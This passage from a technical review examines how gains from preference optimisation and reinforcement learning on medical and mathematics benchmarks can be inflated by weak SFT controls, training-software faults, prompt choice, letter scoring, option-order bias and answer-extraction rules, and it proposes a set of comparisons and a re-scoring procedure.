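where $A$ is accuracy. The 1.4 points in *UltraMedical* are a value of $A(T) - A(S)$, with an SFT checkpoint as $S$. They put an upper limit on what the preference objective added only if more SFT would not have lowered the score.

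Giving the starting model the prompt that works best for it tests whether prompting alone could match the gain from tuning. This matters most when the starting model is a base model, which may have learned the answer but not present it in the expected way.

Comparing the tuned model with an unrelated published model can help someone choose a model, but it provides almost no evidence about a training method, because the two also differ in pretraining, size, data and often prompting. Rahman and colleagues report that their small medical model scored 58.2% on PubMedQA, against 17.8% for Mistral-7B, which is seventy times larger. DPO contributed 0.3 points of that 40-point lead. Random guessing among yes, no and maybe would score about 33%, so Mistral's score probably has more to do with how the questions were presented than with its medical knowledge.

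### Nine DPO variants and an SFT control

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared nine forms of DPO with SFT in *Benchmarking Direct Preference Optimization for Medical Large Vision–Language Models*. They used LLaVA-Med and HuatuoGPT-Vision, two models that take an image along with a question. Both have about 7 billion parameters and had previous medical training. They took 10,000 instructions from each model's own training data. The SFT control learned to imitate the reference answers, and the DPO variants used the same instructions with something added for the model to avoid.

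The table gives average accuracy on three sets of questions about radiology and pathology images, 8,231 questions in all.

| Training | What the model learns to avoid | LLaVA-Med | HuatuoGPT-Vision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | | 38.7 | 49.1 |
| SFT | | 41.0 | 51.9 |
| Text-Hallu | reference answer with errors added by GPT-4o | 41.3 | 53.2 |
| Text-Hallu + SFT loss | the same | 42.0 | 51.7 |
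| Text-Noise | its own answer to a noisy copy of the image | 39.0 | 51.1 |
| Text-Noise + SFT loss | the same | 40.6 | 52.4 |
| IRPO | the worst of 20 answers of its own | 39.0 | 52.7 |
| Image-Noise | giving the reference answer for a noisy image | 40.0 | 49.6 |
| Image-ROI | the same, with noise only on the medically relevant region | 41.0 | 52.4 |
| mDPO | its own answer to a cropped image, and the reference answer for that image | 41.9 | 50.9 |
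| MMedPO | a wrong answer by GPT-4o, and an image with noise on the relevant region | 40.1 | 51.8 |

All 18 DPO runs beat the starting model, but only seven beat SFT, while ten scored lower and one tied. Comparing the runs only with the starting model would therefore have made the evidence for preference training in medicine look stronger than it is. The average DPO variant was 0.5 points below SFT on LLaVA-Med and 0.1 below on HuatuoGPT-Vision. Only Text-Hallu beat SFT on both models, by 0.3 and 1.3 points, and with nine variants tested, one could easily do that by luck. Kim and colleagues conclude that the benefits may come largely from additional training.

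The control is a fairly good match, except in the case of IRPO. IRPO's chosen answers are the model's own best attempts, not the reference answers, so that comparison changes the data as well as the objective. Kim and colleagues also tuned the learning rate (the size of each training update) separately for SFT and DPO. On validation questions for LLaVA-Med, SFT scored 45% at its best settings and 37% after three passes at the highest learning rate they tried. The DPO variant they tuned scored 47%. A poor choice of SFT learning rate would therefore have turned DPO's 2-point lead into a 10-point one.

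On LLaVA-Med, all nine DPO variants scored lower after five passes through the data than after three, while SFT rose from 41% to 42%, level with the best DPO variant. An appendix to the paper presents these figures as confirming that the gains do not come from additional training alone. This claim fits poorly with the main conclusion, and the figures do not really support it, since they show that DPO got worse with more training, not that it beat SFT.

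DPO looked better when experts read longer answers. A physician and a medical student checked 40 image descriptions from each of four versions of LLaVA-Med. They found severe misreadings of the image in 82.5% of the starting model's descriptions, 85% of the SFT model's and 50% of those from Text-Hallu, a DPO variant. The sample is small and some of the severe errors had only become minor ones, but SFT produced no similar drop. Automatic scores for written reports were much less consistent. The completeness score of LLaVA-Med's radiology reports fell from 15.8 to 11.0 after SFT and ranged from 10.8 to 18.3 across the DPO variants.

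Kim and colleagues then tried to build better pairs. They identified four common mistakes from the experts' review: naming the wrong type of scan, confusing left and right, naming the wrong body part, and describing a location too vaguely. GPT-4o rewrote each reference answer to contain one such mistake, for example by changing "right" to "left", while keeping the length, tone and other clinical details the same. LLaVA-Med scored between 45.4% and 45.6% when trained on these pairs with three versions of DPO. The best score was 4.6 points above SFT and 3.6 above the best of the original nine.

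This is the study's strongest result for DPO, and it fits the finding in *LegalDrill* that pairs aimed at a model's actual mistakes help more. But Kim and colleagues chose the 10,000 new training examples by searching for keywords linked to the four mistakes, so the examples may suit the test questions better than the original set did. SFT on the correct answers from the new set would show how much of the 4.6 points comes from the choice of examples, but the paper doesn't report this control, which made the first experiment informative.

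### Weak SFT controls

The measured gain over SFT depends on how well the SFT was done. In *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025), the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 averaged 31.4% on three medical tests before training, 33.4% after ordinary SFT and 42.3% after DAPO, the reinforcement-learning method behind the telecommunications results above. DAPO leads ordinary SFT by about 9 points, but the paper's own variant of SFT, which reweights the training tokens and holds the model close to its starting point, reached 42.0%, within half a point of DAPO. *PriFT* (2026) uses broadly the same medical set-up and reports 42.4% for anchored SFT and 42.0% for its own variant, so the high SFT score does not seem to be a fluke.

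At 70 billion parameters, ordinary SFT lowered the average score from 53.3% to 41.6%. A preference-tuned model could beat that SFT control by 10 points and still score below the starting model. A paper should therefore report the starting model's score even when it has a matched control.

SFT can also fail because of software faults. Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, examined mathematics papers on "mixed-policy" methods, which combine SFT and RLVR in one stage. These papers reported better results than SFT alone or SFT followed by RLVR. They found two faults that had lowered the SFT scores in several of these papers.

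The larger fault was in DeepSpeed, a library for training large models across many processors. A full batch of training examples often does not fit in a graphics processor's memory, so the software splits it into micro-batches. It computes a gradient (the direction in which to adjust the parameters) for each one, adds the gradients together and updates the model. To save more memory, DeepSpeed can run the optimiser, the part that makes the update, on the computer's main processor. In that mode, it passed only the first micro-batch's gradient to the optimiser. With a batch of 64 examples in eight micro-batches, for instance, the model would learn from only eight examples. Training still ran and produced a plausible model, with no obvious sign of the fault.

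The smaller fault affected how OpenRLHF, a training framework, averaged the loss. SFT should give every answer token equal weight. If mini-batch $b$ contains $n_b$ answer tokens with losses $\ell_{b,t}$, and there are $B$ mini-batches, the correct and faulty averages are

$$L_{\text{correct}} = \frac{\sum_b \sum_t \ell_{b,t}}{\sum_b n_b}, \qquad L_{\text{faulty}} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_b \frac{1}{n_b}\sum_t \ell_{b,t}$$

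Suppose one mini-batch has 100 answer tokens with an average loss of 2.0 and another has 900 with an average of 1.0. The correct average over all 1,000 tokens is 1.1. Averaging the two mini-batch averages gives 1.5, because each token in the short mini-batch then counts nine times as much as a token in the long one. Graphics processors working in parallel cause the same distortion if each first averages the loss over its own tokens.

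Limozin and colleagues fixed the faults one at a time and trained three SFT models for each configuration. The average covers five mathematics tests and MMLU-Pro, a harder multiple-choice exam in the style of MMLU.

| SFT software | Average | MMLU-Pro alone |
|---|---|---|
| OpenRLHF with both faults | 48.3 | 43.8 |
| Loss averaging repaired | 49.1 | 44.0 |
| Optimiser repaired | 53.4 | 49.4 |
| Both repaired | 54.0 | 49.8 |
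| verl, a separate framework | 53.8 | 50.2 |

The mixed-policy methods ran in verl, which does not use DeepSpeed, so the optimiser fault weakened only the baselines they were compared with. With working software, SFT followed by RLVR averaged 57.0 on six mathematics tests, compared with 53.2 for the best published mixed-policy result. In another of the papers, the SFT baseline was weak because of its settings, including a learning rate a tenth as high as the others used. Better settings raised that baseline from 48.3 to 53.8 and cut the new method's lead from 7.6 points to 2.1.

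Limozin and colleagues trained two models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, only on mathematics, and could not confirm the exact SFT set-up behind two of the methods. They also note that mixed-policy training might still improve on a properly trained SFT model. The six-point rise on MMLU-Pro is a reason to take the faults seriously for domain questions, since that test is much closer to a medical exam than to competition mathematics.

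The effect on DPO studies is harder to predict. The DeepSpeed fault dates from September 2024 and also affected TRL and Llama-Factory, which many teams use for both SFT and DPO. If both stages ran with the fault, both models would have been worse, and the difference between them could be too large or too small. Anyone with a suspiciously weak control can rerun it in a second framework, as Limozin and colleagues did to confirm their repairs.

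### A separate prompt for each model

Using one prompt for every model, as most papers do, is often unfair. *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Mani and colleagues, 2025) compared ten medical language models with the general models they came from. It mainly tests continued pretraining, in which developers train an existing model further on medical text, so it does not show how much DPO adds. But DPO papers also have to choose prompts, so the study's approach to choosing them carries over well.

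For each model and dataset, Jeong and colleagues tried 110 prompts, combining 11 formats with 10 sets of three worked examples, and kept the one with the best accuracy on up to 500 validation questions. If a medical model's developers had recommended a format, the researchers used it and varied only the examples. They counted a win or a loss only if a statistical test showed that the difference was unlikely to be due to chance.

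On questions about clinical notes, with three examples in the prompt, the medical models won 8 of 30 comparisons (26.7%), tied 5 (16.7%) and lost 17 (56.7%), across ten models and three datasets. On medical knowledge questions without examples, they won 9.0%, tied 56.2% and lost 34.8%.

Jeong and colleagues then repeated the comparison in a way closer to common practice. They chose the prompt to suit the medical model, used the same prompt for the general model, and counted any higher score as a win. The medical models' win rate on knowledge questions rose from 9.0% to 74.2%. Part of this increase comes from dropping the statistical test, which turns nearly every tie into a win or a loss.

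The results for Clinical-Camel-70B show the effect of the prompt alone. With the statistical test still applied, it won none of its knowledge comparisons and lost 36.4% of them when each model had its own prompt. When both models used Clinical-Camel's prompt, it won 54.5% and lost none. On one dataset, the two models' best prompts differed mainly in punctuation, apart from the worked examples. One put the word "Question" between asterisks, followed by an equals sign, and the other put it after hash marks, followed by a colon.

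Medical pretraining had a small benefit when Jeong and colleagues fine-tuned both models in each pair on the same questions. The medical models won 53.8% of knowledge comparisons and lost none, with an average gain of 1.6 points, but 90.7% of comparisons on clinical notes were ties. Fine-tuning teaches both models the test format, so any remaining difference is more likely to reflect knowledge. In a preference study, comparing the tuned model with a matched SFT control likewise helps separate gains in knowledge from familiarity with the format.

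### Seven reinforcement-learning papers

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu raised a similar problem in a 2025 essay on seven widely shared papers about reinforcement learning for reasoning. Several of these papers reported large gains from very little information, such as a single training example, the model's own confidence or even random rewards. Chandak and colleagues compared each paper's score for the starting model with the same model's score in its developer's report or in a standardised evaluation. The papers' scores were often much lower. In quite a few cases, the starting model scored higher in the developer's report or standardised evaluation than the trained model did in the paper.

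The essay suggests several causes, including poor prompt formats, unreliable answer extraction, unsuitable sampling settings and answer-length limits that cut the model off. If training mainly taught the models to cope with these conditions, a better prompt could have done the same. Chandak and colleagues concede that some of their comparisons are not quite fair, because the developer's scores came from prompts with worked examples and some of the papers used none, but they argue that a real improvement in reasoning should at least beat a method that needs no training.

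In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba. Before training, it scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. Rewarding correct answers added 29.1 points, and rewarding answers at random added 21.4. But in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) had measured the untrained model at 64.3%. Against that figure, the gain from rewarding correct answers falls to 14.2 points and the gain from random rewards to 6.5.

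A commenter objected that this subtraction mixes two evaluations. A better one might raise the trained model's score by just as much. If it adds $\delta_S$ to the starting model's score and $\delta_T$ to the tuned model's, then

$$\text{corrected gain} = \text{reported gain} + \delta_T - \delta_S$$

The essay gives evidence about $\delta_S$, which is about 15 points here, but not about $\delta_T$. If the two are equal, the original gain is unchanged. Its authors agreed that the right test would be to run both models through the same evaluation, but as far as they knew, the trained models had not been released. They said their main point was narrower, that if different test-time settings can raise accuracy, it is unclear whether the training improved reasoning. The commenter's view, which seems about right, was that the seven papers offered too little evidence for their conclusions, not that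 the conclusions were wrong.

Hochlehnert and colleagues ran this test on other models, with prompts and settings suited to each. Three versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained with reinforcement learning scored between 76.5% and 79.4% on MATH-500, so gains of 12 to 15 points remained even when the starting model was evaluated well. The developer's own chat version scored 82.9%, higher than all three. Other gains disappeared. For example, the Open-RS models were reported to improve on a small DeepSeek model by 10 to 15 points on several tests, but Hochlehnert and colleagues found no significant improvement.

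There is also some evidence that $\delta_T$ is smaller than $\delta_S$ for the Qwen models. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that the official chat template, the standard wrapper around a user's question, sharply lowers the untrained model's score. Much of the apparent gain from training only restored the score the model had without the template. The Spurious Rewards team's *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* reports that using meaningless placeholder text as the prompt raised the untrained model's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points. The team maintains that its training results hold across several prompts. But in the 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues say that gains from random rewards on Qwen models need not reflect improved capability. According to the review *Checking the Checkers* (2026), the cause is still in dispute, partly because the studies used different prompts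 and models.

These RLVR results come from mathematics. The effect may be smaller in domain studies, because many of them start from a chat model that already handles ordinary prompts. The risk is greatest when a DPO study starts from a base model or reports a starting score well below the one the model's developer published.

### Which comparisons to report

The table lists a reasonable set of comparisons for a paper that claims a gain from preference optimisation. All of them should use the same questions and scoring rule.

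| Compare the tuned model with | Question it answers | What makes it fair |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model, same prompt | How far did the score move during the preference stage? | The exact checkpoint, not a related release |
| Starting model, its own best prompt | Would a better prompt have done as well? | Equal effort on both models' prompts, using validation questions |
| Matched SFT control | Did the preference objective add anything to extra training? | The same questions and chosen answers, a similar training budget, and a separately tuned learning rate |
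| DPO with randomly swapped labels | Did it matter which answer was preferred? | The same pairs and settings as the real run |
| Developer's chat version of the same base model | Is the result better than what anyone can already download? | Its recommended prompt format |
| Unrelated published model | Which model should someone use? | Its own best prompt, and no claim about the training method |

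The run with swapped labels is a suggestion based on the random rewards used by Shao and colleagues. None of the medical studies above includes such a run. Swapping the labels should leave accuracy roughly where it started, and a clear rise would mean that something other than the preferences caused it.

A team with enough compute for only one more training run should use it for the matched SFT control. A prompt search for the starting model needs no training, and Jeong and colleagues report that each trial took 5 to 15 minutes on two to four graphics processors. If the control scores below the starting model, the team should check the control's learning rate and software before giving much weight to DPO's lead over it.

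## How can the rule that reads the answer create a gain?

Even with a matched control and a well-chosen prompt, a program still has to read an answer from each model's output and mark it right or wrong. The common rules for doing this can disagree by far more than the few points DPO usually adds. On one set of stored outputs from a science test, the measured gain from training ranged from −1.8 to 30.6 points across publicly available scoring programs. Under each of these rules, fine-tuning can raise the score without changing the answer the model would give in words.

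### Comparing the probabilities of option letters

In letter scoring, the rule that Hendrycks and colleagues used for GPT-3, the model writes nothing and its most probable option letter counts as its answer. For a question $x$ with option letters $\ell_1, \dots, \ell_K$, the recorded answer is

$$\hat{k} = \arg\max_k \, \log p(\ell_k \mid x)$$

A rule that ranks the answer letters by their probability as the first token works well if the model would start its reply with a letter. Chat models often start with "The" or "Based on" instead, and the rule then ranks letters that the model was very unlikely to write.

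In the chlamydia question, with invented numbers, the model before preference training gives "The" a 90% probability of being the first token, D (syphilis) 4% and A (chlamydia) 3%. Its written reply would conclude that the answer is A, but letter scoring records D because it is the most probable letter. If the chosen answers in the preference pairs open with the letter, the tuned model might give A a probability of 70%. The score on this question then goes from 0 to 1, although the model would have written A both times.

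Such mismatches were common in small chat models a few years ago. On MMLU, *My Answer is C* (2024) found that the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model's most probable letter differed from its written answer in 51.4% of cases. The model scored 41.0% on its written answers and 34.9% by letter. *Look at the Text* (2024) reports a gap of 20.6 points for a 7B Gemma model (50.8% written, 30.2% by letter), but only 0.4 points for a Mistral model of the same size. Learning to open with a letter could by itself raise the letter score of a model like this Gemma by up to about 20 points. Preference training on long, conversational answers could instead lower a model's letter score, even if it answers as well as before.

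### Comparing the full option texts

Some evaluations leave out the letters and compare how probable each option's text is as a continuation of the question. Long options have lower probabilities simply because they contain more tokens, so many evaluations correct for length:

$$\hat{k} = \arg\max_k \, \frac{1}{n_k^{\alpha}} \sum_{t=1}^{n_k} \log p(o_{k,t} \mid x, o_{k,1}, \dots, o_{k,t-1})$$

Here $o_{k,t}$ is token $t$ of option $k$, which has $n_k$ tokens. Setting $\alpha = 0$ adds up the log-probabilities, and $\alpha = 1$ averages them per token.

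Suppose the correct answer, "Chlamydia trachomatis", has six tokens with a total log-probability of −9.0, and a wrong answer, "lupus", has two with a total of −5.0. Comparing totals selects lupus, but comparing averages per token selects chlamydia, at −1.5 against −2.5. If fine-tuning then makes Latin names of bacteria more probable, the total for chlamydia might rise to −4.8. The model would then gain a point when totals are compared, but not when averages are compared, because chlamydia was already selected.

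The training loss may also matter. DPO compares summed log-probabilities and SimPO compares averages, so each may do better when the benchmark scores options the same way. In *MedLLM*, Rahman and colleagues trained on pairs of options and then tested which option was most probable, so training and testing measured much the same quantity. An answer extractor cannot have inflated their gain, but the gain might not appear in written answers.

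Scoring options separately also means that they never appear together in the prompt. Borchmann (2025) argues that this is the main reason ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, has looked so much harder for modern models than its easier companion set. *GYROval* (2026) reports that leaving out the letters lowers scores by 2.1 points on MMLU and 7.0 on CSQA, a test of common sense. A team that takes its baseline from an older leaderboard and scores its own model with all the options in the prompt could therefore report a gain before doing any training.

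### Constrained decoding

Constrained decoding blocks every token that does not fit a permitted pattern. If the pattern is a single letter and the program always takes the most probable permitted token, the result is identical to letter scoring, so it has the same weakness.

A better version lets the model reason freely and forces only the final letter. Every response then ends in a readable answer, which removes most of the advantage of following the expected format. But a model that reaches the length limit before it finishes reasoning also has to give a letter, and on a four-option test it will be right about a quarter of the time by luck. If the starting model often reaches the limit and the tuned model does not, these lucky guesses make the gain look smaller.

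### Option order

A model can also favour a letter regardless of the option's content. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, moved the correct answer of every MMLU question to A, then to B, C and D, and compared the four scores. For Qwen3-1.7B, the best and worst scores differed by 15.3 points when the model answered directly, by 56.9 when the prompt also contained five worked examples, and by 5.1 when the model was told to think step by step. For the 8B version, the differences were 6.6, 6.2 and 5.0 points under the same conditions.

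Larger models did better, and models with extended reasoning were barely affected. But when asked to think step by step, GPT-5.2 differed by 3.6 points in English and 20.8 in Chinese, so even a strong model may be affected on the mainland Chinese questions in MedQA.

Benchmarks usually spread the correct answers across the letters, so a model's bias towards one letter helps on some questions and hurts on others. Preference training can change this bias, for example if A is the answer more often in the chosen responses than in the rejected ones. The change then affects the score on questions where the model gave the top options similar probabilities.

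Ok, Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, tested 41 models on 12 benchmarks with letter scoring, rotating the options so that each one appeared once at every letter. They separate two things that a single bias score mixes together. The flip rate is the share of questions on which the model's chosen option changes as the options rotate. The skew measures how unevenly the answers to those questions fall on the letters. If the spread is the standard deviation across letters of how often the model picks each one, then

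$$\text{spread} = \text{flip rate} \times \text{skew}$$

The equation is exact because a model that always chooses the same option on a question picks each letter once over a full rotation, so only questions where the model changes its answer can make the letter totals uneven. A model that changes its answer on 40% of questions with a skew of 0.05 has the same spread, 0.02, as one that does so on 10% with a skew of 0.20.

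A model's accuracy differs by at most its flip rate between any two rotations of the answer options, so the gain differs by at most the sum of the two models' flip rates.

Ok and colleagues then tried to reduce the bias without training. They divided out the model's estimated bias toward each option letter (a method called PriDe), combined the probabilities from each order of the options and its reverse, or did both. The results are averages for tests with at least three options.

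| Scoring | Accuracy range across correct letters | Model pairs that change rank with order | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain letter scoring | 16.7 points | 15.4% | |
| PriDe | 9.6 points | 15.4% | +0.5 |
| Each order with its reverse | 8.2 points | 10.6% | +2.8 |
| Both | 5.3 points | 10.6% | +2.9 |

Combining two orders added 2.8 points of accuracy, twice the average gain from DPO in *UltraMedical* and *MedLLM*. A small gain under letter scoring could therefore come entirely from steadier handling of the options. However, including the reversed order also made some wrong answers steadier. The share of questions on which the model gave the same wrong answer in every rotation rose by 6.2 points, more than accuracy did.

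Overall accuracy can also stay stable while results on many individual questions change. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) shuffled the answer options on the US law school admission test. Small models' results changed on 25–30% of questions and frontier models' on 0.5–6.2%, but accuracy barely moved because the changes were about equal in both directions.

### Answer extractors

When the model writes its own response, the answer extractor can misread it. In an example from *Optimization before Evaluation* (2026), a model correctly answered 91 to a problem from GSM8K, the school mathematics benchmark, but its closing sentence contained the number 10. The extractor took the last number in the response as the answer, so the response was marked wrong. Changing the prompt to request a final answer that stood out corrected the score.

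Fine-tuning can also raise a score by teaching a model to give its answers in a form the rule can read. Chandak and colleagues listed poor answer extraction among the reasons for low baselines in reinforcement-learning papers. *Medmarks* found that smaller and medically fine-tuned models were more likely to ignore formatting instructions and give correct answers in an unexpected form, so its grader accepts the letter, the exact text of the option, or both.

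*Right Answer, Wrong Score* (Molfese, Moroni and colleagues, 2025) reports that fixed rules for extracting multiple-choice answers often underestimate models' performance, but that language models used as extractors also make systematic errors. Replacing the rules with a model judge is therefore not a complete solution.

### Missing answers

Some responses contain no answer that the program can find, and the way these are scored can greatly affect the measured gain. Suppose that, on 100 four-option questions, the starting model states an answer to 80 and gets 56 right, while the tuned model answers all 100 and gets 66 right.

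| Treatment of missing answers | Starting model | Tuned model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as wrong | 56% | 66% | +10 |
| Leave out | 70% | 66% | −4 |
| Replace with a random guess | 61% | 66% | +5 |

Counting responses with no readable answer as wrong is the safest default, because leaving them out can raise a model's score when it fails to answer hard questions. The share of responses with a readable answer should appear beside the score, since accuracy is that share multiplied by the accuracy among those responses.

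Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, examined nine real extractors and found five different ways of handling a missing answer. One extractor returns the model's whole response when it finds no answer. Scoring by first character then counts a response that opens with the word "Answer" as option A. This credited about 7.0% of the untrained models' outputs and 4.6% of the trained models' outputs as correct.

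Base models cause a further problem, because a likely continuation of the text need not be an attempt at the right answer. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *Position*, point out that textbooks also contain wrong answers as teaching examples. A base model may therefore give a wrong option and then explain why it is wrong. A missing or wrong answer from such a model is not clear evidence of what it has learned.

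### Same answers in a different place

Lyu measured how much of a gain can come from the extractor alone. The study compares base models with versions trained by RLVR on mathematics, with no SFT in between, and tests them on subjects outside mathematics. Its main result comes from four pairs of 7B models tested on up to 500 questions from each of MMLU, the harder MMLU-Pro and ARC-Challenge.

Each model answered every question under two prompts. One asked for the final letter in a box (a LaTeX command that frames text), and the other did not specify a format. Lyu scored the same outputs with extractors copied from public code and with one fixed extractor for both models. The fixed extractor looks for a letter first in a box, then after phrases such as "the answer is" or "Answer:", then on a line of its own, and lastly after "option" or "choice". If it finds nothing, the question counts as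 wrong.

If $S$ is the starting model, $T$ the trained model, $h$ the public extractor and $f$ the fixed one, the two gains are

$$g_h = A(T,h) - A(S,h), \qquad g_f = A(T,f) - A(S,f)$$

and the format gain is the difference between them:

$$D = g_h - g_f = \underbrace{[A(S,f) - A(S,h)]}_{\text{credit the starting model misses}} - \underbrace{[A(T,f) - A(T,h)]}_{\text{credit the trained model misses}}$$

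The format share is $D/g_h$. For example, Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 24.0% to 55.8% on MMLU under an extractor that looks only in the box, but from 53.6% to 57.4% under the fixed extractor. The box-only extractor lowered the starting model's score by 29.6 points and the trained model's by 1.6, so 28.0 points of the 31.8-point gain were format gain.

In one ARC-Challenge question, Anna runs 100 metres and the model has to find her average speed. Qwen2.5-7B, the base model, names option B (5 m/s) in its closing sentence, while the trained model puts the letter B in a box. Both are right, but a box-only extractor gives credit only to the trained model. Over 500 such questions, with a prompt that asked for the box, the extractors gave these gains:

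| Extractor | Where it looks | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| MATH evaluation code | last box only | +30.6 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | last box, otherwise the whole response | +30.6 |
| Lyu's fixed extractor | box, then stated answers in the text | +9.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math | box, then letters in the text | +1.0 |
| simple-evals | a line with "Answer:" and a letter | −1.8 |

The format gain is 30.6 − 9.8 = 20.8 points, or 68% of the reported gain. The remaining 9.8 points probably still include some format gain, because the fixed extractor found no answer in 56 of the base model's outputs but only 7 of the trained model's. The Qwen2.5-Math extractor found the right answer in 43 of those 56. When language models read the responses to 80 of these questions, the base and trained models were both right 90% of the time.

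The pooled result covers 46 comparisons with a clear reported gain, each a combination of model pair, benchmark, prompt and extractor. The average gain was 22.5 points with the public extractors and 4.0 with the fixed extractor, so 82% of the gain was format gain. Among outputs on non-mathematics questions in which the fixed extractor found an answer, 26.6% of the base models' outputs contained a box, compared with 58.3% of the trained models'. On free-form mathematics, where base and trained models both boxed nearly all their answers, the box-only extractors showed almost no format gain.

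To check the fixed extractor, Lyu had two language models read 2,720 responses without seeing the answer key or which model had written each response. A third model settled disagreements. Where the fixed extractor had found a letter, their readings matched it 98.6% of the time. The format share based on their readings was 77%, but the sample is too small to distinguish this from 82%, and no person has checked the responses. Asking for the box in the prompt lowered the share only a little, from 86% to 79%.

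The 82% depends on the prompt, the extractor and the comparisons included, so it is not a general correction for published gains. The prompts and the choice of box-first extractors for these benchmarks were Lyu's own. The format share was 56% under the Qwen2.5-Math extractor, which also accepts letters in the text. Published scores for most of these models came from a script based on that extractor's code. A different prompt cut the share to 31% for one pair on MMLU. Including every comparison with a non-zero reported gain lowered the pooled figure to 75%.

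All four pairs also come from related training recipes. The effect did not appear in a larger model, a 32B Qwen model trained with DAPO, where the format share was 2%. Its base model already boxed 99% of its answers when asked, so training had little formatting left to improve. The different result could be due to the model's size, its training recipe or the base model itself, and one pair is not enough to tell which.

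Still, the conditions for a format gain are common. Lyu found 17 sets of multiple-choice results outside the training domain among 18 recent releases of reasoning models. At least 13 of those sets came from generated text. One widely used evaluation tool compares letter probabilities on MMLU by default but extracts written answers on MMLU-Pro, so a model can have a format gain on one of these tests and none on the other.

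### Could DPO produce the same effect?

The equation for $D$ implies that DPO can produce a large format gain only if the starting model loses a lot of credit because of where it puts its answers and the tuned model loses much less. The second condition is plausible if the chosen answers end in the expected format more often than the rejected ones, as could easily happen when a strong model writes the chosen answers and a weak one the rejected ones.

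The first condition is less likely to hold in DPO studies than in Lyu's, because most of them begin with SFT. If the SFT answers already use the benchmark's format, DPO can add little to the score by correcting the format. The risk of a gain that comes from format is higher when a team applies DPO directly to a released chat model and reports the gain over that model.

RLVR can produce a format gain even when training starts from a chat model. In *Learned Reporting Preferences in RLVR Can Conflict with the Current Request*, Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026) trained chat models on GSM8K and scored them with two rules. The strict rule takes the number after four hash marks, and the lenient one falls back on the last number in the response. The 1.5B Qwen2.5 model gained 64.3 points under the strict rule and 4.6 under the lenient one. The 7B version gained 13.9 points under the strict rule and lost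 0.2 under the lenient one. Putting one worked example in the prompt raised the 1.5B model's starting score from 11.1% to 55.5%, so most of its strict gain was available without training.

RLVR rewards the format directly here, which ordinary DPO does not. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a similar pattern after GRPO on GSM8K, with strict accuracy on MATH-500 rising by 13 points and lenient accuracy by 3. But Chang and colleagues also changed only the marker before the final answer in the training texts of an SFT experiment, and this reversed which of two formats the model preferred with all three random seeds. A model can therefore learn an answer format from example texts alone, and the chosen answers in DPO are also example texts.

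Direct evidence from DPO suggests that the effect is real but often smaller, and that it can raise or lower scores. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), a report on the Ling models, describes a DPO stage meant to repair formatting. The developers applied the loss only to the formatting parts of each answer, so as not to penalise valid reasoning in rejected answers. All seven listed benchmark scores were 0.4 to 6.6 points higher than after ordinary DPO. This is good evidence that preference pairs can raise scores through format, though scoring the same outputs with a lenient extractor would show how much of the rise was format gain.

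*TUR-DPO* (2026) introduces a variant of DPO. Formatting got worse, but the variant still led ordinary DPO by 4.1 points on GSM8K. The lead grew to 6.1 points when the researchers added a program that caught missing answers. The original scoring had hidden part of the gain, but the program could also ask the model to answer again, so some of the increase may have come from second attempts.

For a medical or legal exam, these results make a format gain from DPO a realistic possibility, but they say little about its size.

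### When following a format is useful

A format gain can be useful. If hospital software reads a diagnosis code from a fixed field, it cannot use a correct code that appears elsewhere in the response. *MeXtract* (2025) trained small models to extract details such as a dataset's licence from scientific papers and return them in a set structure. Adding DPO after SFT raised average scores by 0.7, 1.0 and 0.2 points at three model sizes. Producing the structure was part of the task, so better formatting counts as a real improvement.

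In a pilot test with a different prompt, Lyu found that 45% of a base model's MMLU outputs had no readable answer, compared with 24% after RLVR. Among outputs with a readable answer, accuracy was nearly the same, at 55.8% before training and 56.7% after. The trained model would be more helpful to someone who needs an answer, but there is little sign that training added to its knowledge.

Training can teach a model one answer format while making it worse at following instructions to use another. Before training, the 7B Qwen model in the study by Chang and colleagues put its answer after four hash marks 95% of the time when asked to. After RLVR that rewarded boxed answers, this rate fell by 35 to 74 percentage points in four of five runs, and almost all the responses that didn't use the requested format used the box instead. Such a model would score well on a test that expects a box but fail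 in software that expects any other format. A team that presents better formatting as a benefit should therefore test at least one format that the training did not use.

### Re-scoring stored outputs

Checking for a format gain requires no new training, and no GPU if the team has saved the outputs. The reported effect may well survive the check. *Knowledge or Calculator?* (2026) re-scored 17,820 stored runs of financial agents under ten scoring schemes, and the benefit of giving the agents curated skills stayed between 0.138 and 0.161. The re-scoring also uncovered one run that had scored above the maximum of 1.

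For a preference-tuned model, the procedure is as follows.

1. Save every full output from the starting model, the matched SFT control and the tuned model, along with the prompts, chat template, token limit and option order.
2. Score all three models with the original extractor. Name the extractor, and report how often it finds an answer for each model.
3. Write a second extractor that accepts a boxed letter, a clearly stated letter or the exact text of an option. Settle its rules before looking at the gains, use the same rules for every model, and count missing answers as wrong.
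4. Subtract the gain under the second extractor from the original gain. The difference is the format gain. Do this once with the starting model as the baseline and once with the control.
5. Have someone read a random sample of responses without knowing which model wrote them. Include responses where the extractors disagree and where neither finds an answer.
6. Check how often the second extractor finds an answer. Lyu required at least 50% for each model and a difference of no more than 20 points between them. If the outputs fall short of this, re-scoring cannot settle the question, and the team should generate new ones with a clearer prompt or a higher token limit.
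7. If the original score came from letter probabilities, run both models again with the options rotated through every position and compare their average accuracy.

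## How reliable are answer keys and model judges?

Re-scoring stored outputs can show whether a program read each answer properly, but not whether the answer key is right or, for free-text answers, whether a model judge (a language model that decides if an answer is correct) marks them accurately. Audits find that a few per cent of questions in most medical tests are doubtful, but these usually change a measured gain very little. A model judge's mistakes can distort the gain more, because they may depend on which model wrote the answer.

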